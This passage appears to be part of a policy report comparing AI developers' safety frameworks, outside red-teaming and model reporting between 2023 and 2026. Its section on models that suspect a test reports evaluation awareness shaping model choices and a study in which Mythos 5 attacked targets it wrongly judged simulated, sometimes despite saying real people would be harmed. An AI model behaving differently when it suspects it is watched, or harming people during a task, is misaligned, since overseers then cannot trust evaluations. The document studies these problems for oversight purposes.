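The four researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) examined Anthropic's policy in more detail than the Cambridge reviewers had. The IAPS team counted 27 detailed recommendations on capability scaling. Each researcher picked the six that seemed most essential, and the team examined those that at least two had chosen but gave no scores.

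The IAPS team praised Anthropic's plans to forecast capabilities and to pause, and recommended that other companies also commit to pausing. Its main criticism was of how much risk Anthropic would accept. The maximum frequency that other industries tolerate for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model might reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The team interpreted this as a doubling of the existing risk.

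The IAPS team cited one estimate that put the chance of a biological catastrophe without AI at about 1% a year. A model that doubled that chance would add a risk 100 times higher than the most permissive tolerance in that range. The team tentatively proposed setting the ASL-4 threshold within the range and the ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower. It also wanted thresholds stated as absolute risk rather than as an increase relative to existing risk, because estimates of existing risk vary and a company could choose a convenient one.

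The comparison shows how much risk a phrase like "primary source" can allow. But the proposed figures would not make the thresholds testable in the government's sense. A catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 years is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency, and experts could produce very different estimates from the same test results. The IAPS team acknowledged that some risks would be hard to quantify, and suggested that governments or an industry body develop standard thresholds.

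Its other recommendations were easier to carry out. Anthropic had mentioned contacting governments about risk only in the case of a reckless bad actor, so the team asked it to set a lower threshold for alerting governments. The team also wanted outside verification of test results starting at ASL-3, while Anthropic had suggested external audits only in its early ideas for ASL-4.

### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

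Less than eight weeks after publishing its response, OpenAI published the policy it had promised (OpenAI, 2023). It would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical risk, both before and after adding safeguards. The ratings covered the four areas it had named, with radiological and nuclear threats added to the chemical and biological ones. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards. If a model still rated critical, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer.

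A model's rating before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect it from theft. For that rating, staff would test versions they had fine-tuned for misuse, to approximate the worst case. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase.

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework were less exact than its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, suggested when he presented it as a scientific approach in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). A medium rating for cybersecurity meant that the model made skilled attackers more productive, for example by doubling their speed. A high rating for persuasion meant that the model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a term that two observers could easily interpret differently. OpenAI called its levels speculative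 and left the details of the tests to a scorecard, but it published only an illustrative template of that scorecard.

The chief executive or their delegate would make the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group could recommend a pause, which OpenAI called a last resort, but could not block a decision. The board could overrule the company's leaders. Independent auditors would check the test results as often as the advisory group decided, or when the leadership or board asked. OpenAI had answered the Cambridge reviewers' main questions by setting levels in advance and naming conditions for stopping, but the company would still largely decide whether a model met those conditions.

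### The Seoul commitments and the later frameworks

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul. The company replaced the risk categories it had been exploring with "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It planned to test models often enough to have early warning before they reached a level. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or add other measures such as more precise tests. It planned to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

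At the Seoul summit, all seven companies that had answered the UK government signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with nine others. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government had presented pausing as one of several options in 2023, and seven months later companies including Meta and Amazon had promised it in principle, although each could still choose its own thresholds.

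In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published ahead of the Paris summit, OpenAI pointed to its existing framework. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published their first frameworks the same month. Meta's included the conditions missing from its 2023 response. The company would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. If a model uniquely enabled such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. The word "uniquely" makes the condition for stopping hard to meet, since Meta could keep developing a model if other tools made the same attack possible.

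Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* introduced "critical capability thresholds", beyond which a model could cause severe harm to public safety. When tests show that a model has crossed one, the development team must apply "appropriate safeguards". Amazon repeated this in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where it said the safeguards would be in place before it deployed the model. This commitment sets a condition for release, but outsiders can't tell from it when Amazon would stop training.

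Microsoft stopped relying on OpenAI's policy and set its own risk levels for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. The joint board's check had applied only to releases, and this commitment extended it to training.

### Which conditions for pausing changed

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original policy with one that set capability thresholds for weapons and for AI that can carry out AI research. Crossing a threshold would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also downgraded the old autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more evaluation without automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards. It had concluded that the ability to replicate was a less important warning sign than the ability to do AI research, so the change may have improved the policy's focus.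 But it left outsiders with less to check, because the old threshold's 50% success rate had been the most testable trigger in the original policy.

Anthropic also extended the interval for new tests of fine-tuned models from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In another change, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and thereby put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its model would then add little extra risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. This clause allowed a version of the reasoning that Anthropic had ruled out in 2023, when it refused to count rivals' models in its baseline because doing so could start a race to the bottom.

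Later revisions made some conditions stricter. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had added thresholds for weapons and AI research at its fourth safety level (ASL-4). Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, cited them in rejecting a claim that the company had never defined ASL-4, and said that it had tested Opus 4 against both before release. Anthropic had now supplied the definition whose absence led critics to call the earlier policy an IOU, but it had not yet specified all the safeguards that a model at that level would need.

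Opus 4 was also the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. It had the safeguards ready and did not pause. Defenders of the policy could point out that Anthropic had finished the safeguards in time, while critics could object that the threshold had not stopped the company. Anthropic's inability to tell whether its own model had met the threshold also showed that companies were still far from having tests on which all observers would agree. Anthropic acted early, as the government had advised in cases of uncertainty. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still provided for restricting deployment and further scaling if the required safeguards were missing.

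In February 2025, Google DeepMind added that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers had similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. In April, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) attributed OpenAI's change to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

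OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also dropped persuasion from the risks that could block a release. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI made one condition firmer by saying that if a model reached the critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

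OpenAI sometimes acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology from July 2025. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, while strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

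The largest retreat came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, which had earned the company much of its credit in 2023. It also separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from those it recommended to the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests had often been inconclusive and that governments had been slow to act. According to *Time*, the company would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

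### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he did not present it as the result of a model crossing a threshold. As in the pause it described in 2023, Anthropic held back training to work on safety, but it chose the timing itself, and outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a published test result.

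Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This pause is closer to the original policy because it makes release depend on a safeguard, though Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. In a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The training delay may have little direct effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

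The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. The proposal was not prompted by OpenAI reaching an existing threshold. Shared limits would also address the problem behind the clauses about competitors, since no company would have to stop alone.

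OpenAI suggested basing thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity comes closer to the testable thresholds the UK government demanded than most of the conditions in the companies' frameworks, because anyone who runs the same model on the same text will get the same number. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of text.

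## Model evaluations, red teaming and access for outside testers

A company cannot apply a capability threshold without testing what its models can do. The UK government asked for two kinds of test, model evaluations and red teaming. Model evaluations, such as a scored set of fixed questions, produce measurements that other people can repeat, while red teaming depends more on the skill of the testers. Of the seven companies, only OpenAI described in any detail what its tests for dangerous abilities had found. None said how much time or access outside testers would get.

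### The four practices

Under the first practice, the government wanted companies to test models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, deception and help with making weapons. It also wanted them to check whether a model might use its abilities in ways that neither its developer nor its users wanted, for example by copying itself onto other computers. Companies would also look for bias and other harms to society, and for weaknesses in the system's own security.

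The second dealt with when to test. Before training a model, a company would test earlier or similar ones to learn how dangerous abilities grow with size. It would then test the new model at planned points during training, extensively before release, and regularly afterwards, since a major update could make old results obsolete. Businesses that build products on the model would run tests suited to their own setting, using information from the developer.

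Under the third practice, independent outside testers would check the company's claims, especially before release, when their findings could still change the release decision. The government gave a reason for each kind of access it wanted the testers to have.

| What outside testers should get | Why |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Riskier and more complex models may take longer to test |
| A secure way to fine-tune the model | Testers cannot otherwise judge what people could do with a model that spread widely |
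| Versions without safeguards | Users may find ways around the safeguards |
| Related models and internal measurements | Comparing models that differ only in size or data helps to forecast the next one |
| All parts of the finished product, where possible | The flaw may be in a filter or a plug-in |
| Freedom to share results | Governments, users and other developers can act on them |

Some of these conditions conflict with security, because sharing copies of a model outside the company makes theft more likely. The government suggested that testers who could not protect a copy work through an interface that prevents copying, and that companies consider identity checks. Tests involving national security might need officials with security clearance and a secure environment. Companies could also stop testers from publishing trade secrets, dangerous details or information that would distort competition.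 The government set no minimum period for testing, so each company could decide how much time was enough to meet the first condition.

The fourth practice was to help improve the tests and share new methods where this was safe. The government acknowledged that many important properties had no accepted test, and that nobody knew how well existing tests predicted a model's behaviour.

Soares considered evaluations "at least harmless" and red teaming reasonable, and noted that red teamers may need privacy to work properly. He thought such testing was mainly valuable because it might make it obvious sooner that AI development had to stop. This benefit depends on what a company does after a bad result, which was a matter for its scaling policy.

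### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had outside experts test whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, create dangers when connected to other tools, or replicate itself.

The testers assessed weapons risks in four fields with both civilian and military uses. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and compared how long the research took. GPT-4 made it faster, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 would not by itself enable anyone to develop or acquire such weapons. Its main concern was that GPT-4 could produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could understand.

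Comparing GPT-4 with a search engine was sensible because it measured what the model added to tools people already had. But the only measurement in OpenAI's account of these tests is "several hours". The company did not report the number of testers or questions, the average time saved, how often GPT-4 gave wrong answers, or who judged its accuracy. Without these details, outsiders could not repeat the test on the next model and tell whether the risk had grown.

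OpenAI hired cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough for it to process at once, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. Other testers tried it on social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access. It struggled to list targets and to use recent information, but wrote realistic phishing messages when a tester supplied background on the victim. In response, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI gave no success rates for any of these tasks.

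OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit behind ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In preliminary experiments, early versions of the model were ineffective at the task, and ARC concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to replicate on its own. OpenAI did not say how long ARC had, whether it could fine-tune the model, or how far the early versions differed from the one the public received. OpenAI also listed the risks of connecting GPT-4 to other tools among the subjects of the tests, but reported no separate finding on them.

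The company also tested DALL-E 3, its image generator, for diagrams and visual instructions that might help someone make or acquire weapons. Testers found minimal risk, which OpenAI attributed to inaccurate images, the system's refusals, and the materials and further access that a weapon-maker would still need. Users may get around refusals, but OpenAI did not report results for a version without them, so readers cannot tell how much of the low risk came from the model's lack of ability. The government's condition about versions without safeguards was meant to separate a model's lack of ability from the effect of its safeguards.

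### Google DeepMind's reasons for caution

Google DeepMind had tests in place for the harms it understood best, such as unsafe content and unfair treatment of different groups. It had no results to report on biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion, or autonomous replication because it was still "scoping" those tests, which it said "may be appropriate" for future launches.

Google DeepMind gave more detail about how it used tests. Development teams used them to improve a model. Separate internal teams ran other tests, which they withheld from the developers so that nobody could tune a model to pass them, and reported the results to the company's governance bodies. Outside evaluators widened the range of tests. The company was also giving outsiders "structured access" to one of its leading models, but it did not say which model or on what conditions.

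The company gave several reasons why satisfactory evaluation methods are hard to establish, besides its points about legitimacy and tests becoming targets. Abilities can rise quickly from one model to the next. A concept such as bias can be tested in many ways, and the results may disagree. Models differ in how much text they can process and whether they can look things up, which makes scores hard to compare. Some realistic tests, such as those in a biology laboratory or with customers using a live product, face practical or legal obstacles.

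OpenAI's weapons test shows why that last obstacle matters. Timing how quickly people find information is legal and fairly cheap, but it doesn't show much about whether they could carry out the laboratory work. Google DeepMind's reasons therefore justify caution in interpreting results, but they don't explain why a company should have none, since OpenAI faced the same difficulties and still learned something about GPT-4.

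### What the other five companies reported

Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* fills less than a page. It lists tests by ARC, by a Stanford project that compares language models, and by a contractor that looked for misuse relevant to national security, but gives no findings from them. The company had set out its testing plans in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the short answer understates how much it had written on the subject. Anthropic also called for more US government funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that the agency could take a central role in testing.

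Microsoft concentrated on finished products. Its red team, founded in 2018, repeated the same attack several times, because a prompt that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Testers examined both the model and the product before a limited preview of Bing Chat, the company's GPT-4-based search assistant. Microsoft then measured how often the assistant produced harmful content or claims its sources did not support, but did not publish the rates.

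Meta used employees, contract workers and outside vendors to test Llama 2, with methods that included role play, misspelt requests and long conversations. It also tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", and did not define "marginal". Mitigation is harder to rely on in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards with further training.

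Meta and several other companies had submitted models to a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Meta counted more than 2,500 participants. An event of that size can uncover many ways to make a chatbot misbehave, but tests for weapons risks need specialists. The government thought some of these tests might need officials with security clearance.

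Amazon recorded who carried out each test, whether a person or a machine judged the result, and how statistically reliable the result was. It brought in outside experts when a risk required knowledge that its developers lacked. It published no scores to support its judgement that the Titan models added no risk. Inflection was investigating whether its models posed a biosecurity risk and planned to extend the work to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but reported no findings.

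The companies' promises about outside testers differed more than their results.

| Company | Outside testing reported | What it said about future models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ARC and other experts tested GPT-4 early; experts also tested DALL-E 3 | It red-teams each major new model and had invited outside experts to join a network |
| Anthropic | ARC, the Stanford project and a contractor | No promise in this answer |
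| Google DeepMind | Outside evaluators, DEF CON, access to one unnamed model | More work with third parties, not tied to a release |
| Microsoft | No independent testers named | Independent experts would test its own highly capable models before release |
| Meta | Vendors and DEF CON | No promise in this answer |
| Amazon | Vendors, where it needed their expertise | No promise tied to a release |
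| Inflection | Commissioned experts, including mental health professionals | Every model must pass third-party red teaming before any public launch |

Inflection's promise was the firmest because it covered every launch and required the model to pass. Microsoft's applied only to models that it "may" train in future, and the company did not say what would follow from a bad result. All seven companies had already promised the White House that outside experts would test their models, so the UK request gave them a chance to add terms. None guaranteed testers a set period of time, fine-tuning access, a version without safeguards or the right to publish. A company could keep either of the two promises by hiring a single firm for a short time and keeping the firm's report private.

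### What the summit agreed on government testing

On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park with the seven companies that had answered the UK request, along with Mistral and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), those present recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place before and after release. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be available, if they could do so safely.

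The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a stronger agreement than the statement on testing does. It states that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and that the companies would support independent testing of their next models. The statement on testing contains no such promise by the companies. It makes developers responsible for testing and governments responsible for oversight, but does not require any company to hand over a model. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding.

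Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that until then only the companies had tested their new models, and that they should not "mark their own homework". ARC had in fact tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Sunak's broader point still held because the companies could have refused it access.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute's first task was to prepare to test the models due in 2024. Some participants suggested going further, by having governments test models early in training or presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. The summit left both ideas to later meetings.

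### How the UK and US institutes gained access

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gained access by cooperating with individual companies. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind had worked with it since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models. A December 2025 memorandum extended this work to research, including joint publications and shared access to models, data and ideas. Google DeepMind also used commercial and non-profit testers for Gemini 3, including Apollo Research, though critics had earlier disputed the company's openness about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

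A sister institute in the United States, housed at NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both.

The UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That total included open-source models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Anyone can test those models without permission, so the total does not show how many companies gave the institute early access.

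Early access remained voluntary in the United States in 2026. A presidential order asked companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August. The resulting framework tests models' hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK's 2023 list was much broader and also covered weapons, loss of control and harms to society. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also described as voluntary.

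### How the terms compare with the 2023 conditions

The UK institute has had access to a model without safeguards in at least one important case. When it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities in 2026, the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The government had recommended this kind of access, which let testers measure what the model could do instead of how often it refused. It also made the security of the test more important, as the incident in the report's title showed.

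Testers' freedom to publish has varied. The institute's trends report combined results from many models, so readers could follow the general rise in ability but not judge one company's release. After the Mythos 5 tests, however, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. Outsiders could compare the two, which they could not do with OpenAI's summary of the GPT-4 tests. Other testers' work has also appeared in a company's own documents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on the model's capabilities among the contents of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2.

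The conditions on time and fine-tuning are harder to assess. Google DeepMind's announcement of its memorandum promises access to models but gives no testing period and does not mention fine-tuning. In the United States, outsiders could not compare the White House's framework for testing AI models with these conditions in September 2026, because the White House had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

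Testers' independence has also become a concern. The UK government's 2023 paper dealt with conflicts of interest between testers and the companies. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US centre for AI testing, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government tester free of commercial pressure can still face political pressure over a finding that would delay an American model.

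### Models that suspect a test

None of the seven responses discussed whether a model might recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Google DeepMind came closest when it warned that developers might optimise for a test, but that warning was about developers rather than models. By 2026 models had become better at recognising tests.

Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

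That figure does not show whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. Anthropic allows its models to notice tests but wants them to behave the same either way. If Anthropic could show that they do, a high rate of suspicion would matter much less.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the UK institute's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies, and advised testers to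 treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

When a policy rests on evaluations, reassuring results are less reliable than alarming ones. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails or behaves well may lack the ability, tend not to do it, or be responding to signs that it is being tested. This problem matters most where the frameworks let a company proceed because its tests found nothing wrong. In 2023 the government advised companies to set low thresholds, use other evidence and keep testing after release, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

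Companies can also monitor what models do in actual use. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes safety as increasingly dependent on such monitoring, along with audits before release and investigations after incidents. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that its pre-release tests had found signs that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening too.

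## Model reports, incident reports and what governments were told

By October 2023 several developers were already publishing a model card or system card with their major releases, a public document describing what the model can do, where it fails, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. The UK government also wanted companies to inform governments before and during training, and to report accidents. All seven companies described documents for customers or the public, but none made a checkable promise to tell governments anything new.

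### What the government wanted companies to report

The first of the three practices concerned the company as a whole. The company would tell the authorities how it assessed risks and governed itself, perhaps updating them every 12 months, and would report incidents and near-misses. These included any breach of the company's security and any case in which an AI system "causes substantial harm or is close to doing so", even if the company had not released the system. A report could give the dates, the model, the people affected and how the company might have avoided the incident. The UK government wanted to hear about incidents that pointed to more severe risks "as soon as possible after they occur", but it set no deadline in days.

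Under the second practice, companies would report on individual models at three stages.

| Stage | What governments would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The model's design and intended uses, where the computing power is and who supplies it, planned tests, and the dangerous abilities the company expects | Nothing specified |
| During training | Test results at each checkpoint, any dangerous abilities that emerge and whether the company expected them, and changes of plan | Nothing specified |
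| At release | Full details of the model, its risks, the tests and the safeguards | A model card or similar report, without details that would help attackers or competitors |

When releasing a model, a company could also say how long it had spent testing, how independent the testers were, what access they had, and what the model could do with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 tests left out most of these details.

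The third practice was to share different versions with different audiences. Central government bodies, including security agencies, would get the complete version, other AI companies a more limited one, and the public a general summary. The government reasoned that a summary of a weapons test can inform people safely, while a description of how the testers obtained dangerous answers could help others obtain them too. Officials could also pass commercially sensitive lessons on to the industry in anonymised form.

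Only model cards were already an established practice. The government described the other practices as "areas for future consideration" and conceded that companies could not easily report to authorities that did not yet exist. A company that had never told a government about a training run was therefore not behind its competitors in October 2023. It could still have promised to do so once there was an authority to receive the information, and the UK already had a Frontier AI Taskforce that was working with Google DeepMind on testing.

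### What the seven companies wrote

Donelan's department had asked the companies what they shared, "with whom and for what purposes", and how they checked that it was accurate. It listed governments first among its examples of recipients. Most companies described the documents but said little about who received them.

Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* is a single paragraph, but it contains the firmest promise in this area, that the company "will be releasing model cards as part of all future model releases". OpenAI listed four system cards. It had published those for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 before the July commitments, and it published those for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features after the commitments but before either feature reached ChatGPT. It called publishing cards for the new systems it deployed a key part of its approach, which describes its current practice without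 promising to continue it.

Google DeepMind had included model cards in its technical papers on the language models PaLM and Gopher, and its researchers had helped to create the format. It also mentioned its conference papers and the more than 14,000 citations of its AlphaFold paper. Citations are evidence that other scientists use the company's research, but they contain no information about the risks of its next model. Google DeepMind said it was "working to evolve our disclosure practices" for future models. It recommended that developers maintain or contribute to a public database of problems with AI systems, and pointed to the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,000 reports, but it did not promise to add its own incidents.

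Meta had published a research paper, a model card and a developer guide with Llama 2. It had also just added two system cards for its consumer products to its existing 22. Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" for customers who build on its services and relied on OpenAI's system cards for the underlying models. It also repeated a promise it had made in July to publish an annual report on how it governed AI. Inflection kept a public web page on its safety policies and known problems. It was setting up a process to publish safety documentation with each new model, and planned a more technical safety paper.

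Amazon described its AI Service Cards, which tell customers a service's intended uses and limits, its design, some test results and how best to use it. The company was developing one for Titan. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, Amazon lost points because its response mentioned neither risk management nor model cards, did not consider sharing more with governments and did not commit to outside audits. The criticism about risk management is wrong as worded, since Amazon's section on testing discusses it. The one about model cards is harsh, because a service card serves much the same purpose. But the reviewers were right about governments, which Amazon's answer does not mention.

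The other companies offered governments little more. The Cambridge team found that none of the six companies it scored did particularly well on this practice. Meta only restated its loosely worded July commitment. Google DeepMind mentioned discussions with policymakers and listed "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" among the measures it might recommend for riskier models. Microsoft called for close coordination and "information flows" between companies and regulators, but as part of the licensing system it wanted governments to create. OpenAI and Anthropic offered governments nothing in their answers on reporting.

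Inflection came closest, supporting "official government channels for model reporting" and saying it intended to work with policymakers on designing them. This was not in the July text, but Inflection gave no date and did not list what it would report.

Several companies were more willing to inform one another. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft described work on a confidential way to disclose dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Anthropic that summer. OpenAI said that disclosing such findings more widely could be dangerous. That is a good reason to withhold them from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government with security-cleared staff. The Forum later announced an agreement under which its members share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic,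 Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories and found the details of how the agreement is used unclear.

### Whether reports appeared with new models

Anthropic has largely kept its promise, publishing cards for its main models from Claude 3 in March 2024 to Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Microsoft published its first annual report in May 2024 and a second in June 2025. Amazon also did what it had planned, releasing a service card for Titan Text Premier in May 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Its cloud division, AWS (2024), announced cards for the newer Nova models that December. These cards are mainly guides for customers, so they meet Amazon's own plan better than the government's request for an account of dangerous capabilities.

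OpenAI has sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1 that spring, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some force, since the UK request concerned only frontier models, but it lets a company choose which models need a report by deciding which are at the frontier. In 2023, OpenAI had also described its safety reports as documents for "new AI systems that we deploy", without limiting them to frontier models.

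Meta's reporting became thinner after Llama 2. Critics found the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, short and lacking in detail.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google had opened the model to all users of its free service, but it had not published a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google planned to collect feedback from a limited release and publish the card when the model went into full production.

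On 9 April the card was still missing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with what Google had publicly promised. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing best, covering safety tests, limitations and effects on society. At Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risks. Google did not answer when the reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

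The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short (eight pages by one count, six by another), had only a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report followed in June.

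On 29 August, 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. Those who signed included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester and give the dates of the tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

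Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed Google's decision to release the model on 25 March.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* made two charges. The first was that Google had broken the spirit of a promise to assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". This charge is the weaker one, because Google said it had done internal tests in time, and the promise let it decide whether to use outside tests. The second was that Google had explicitly broken its promise to explain the role of governments. Google did explain it, but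 only five months after the release and after reporters had asked directly. The Seoul text set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late explanation still kept the promise. However, an explanation that comes after hundreds of millions of people have access to a model is of little use to them.

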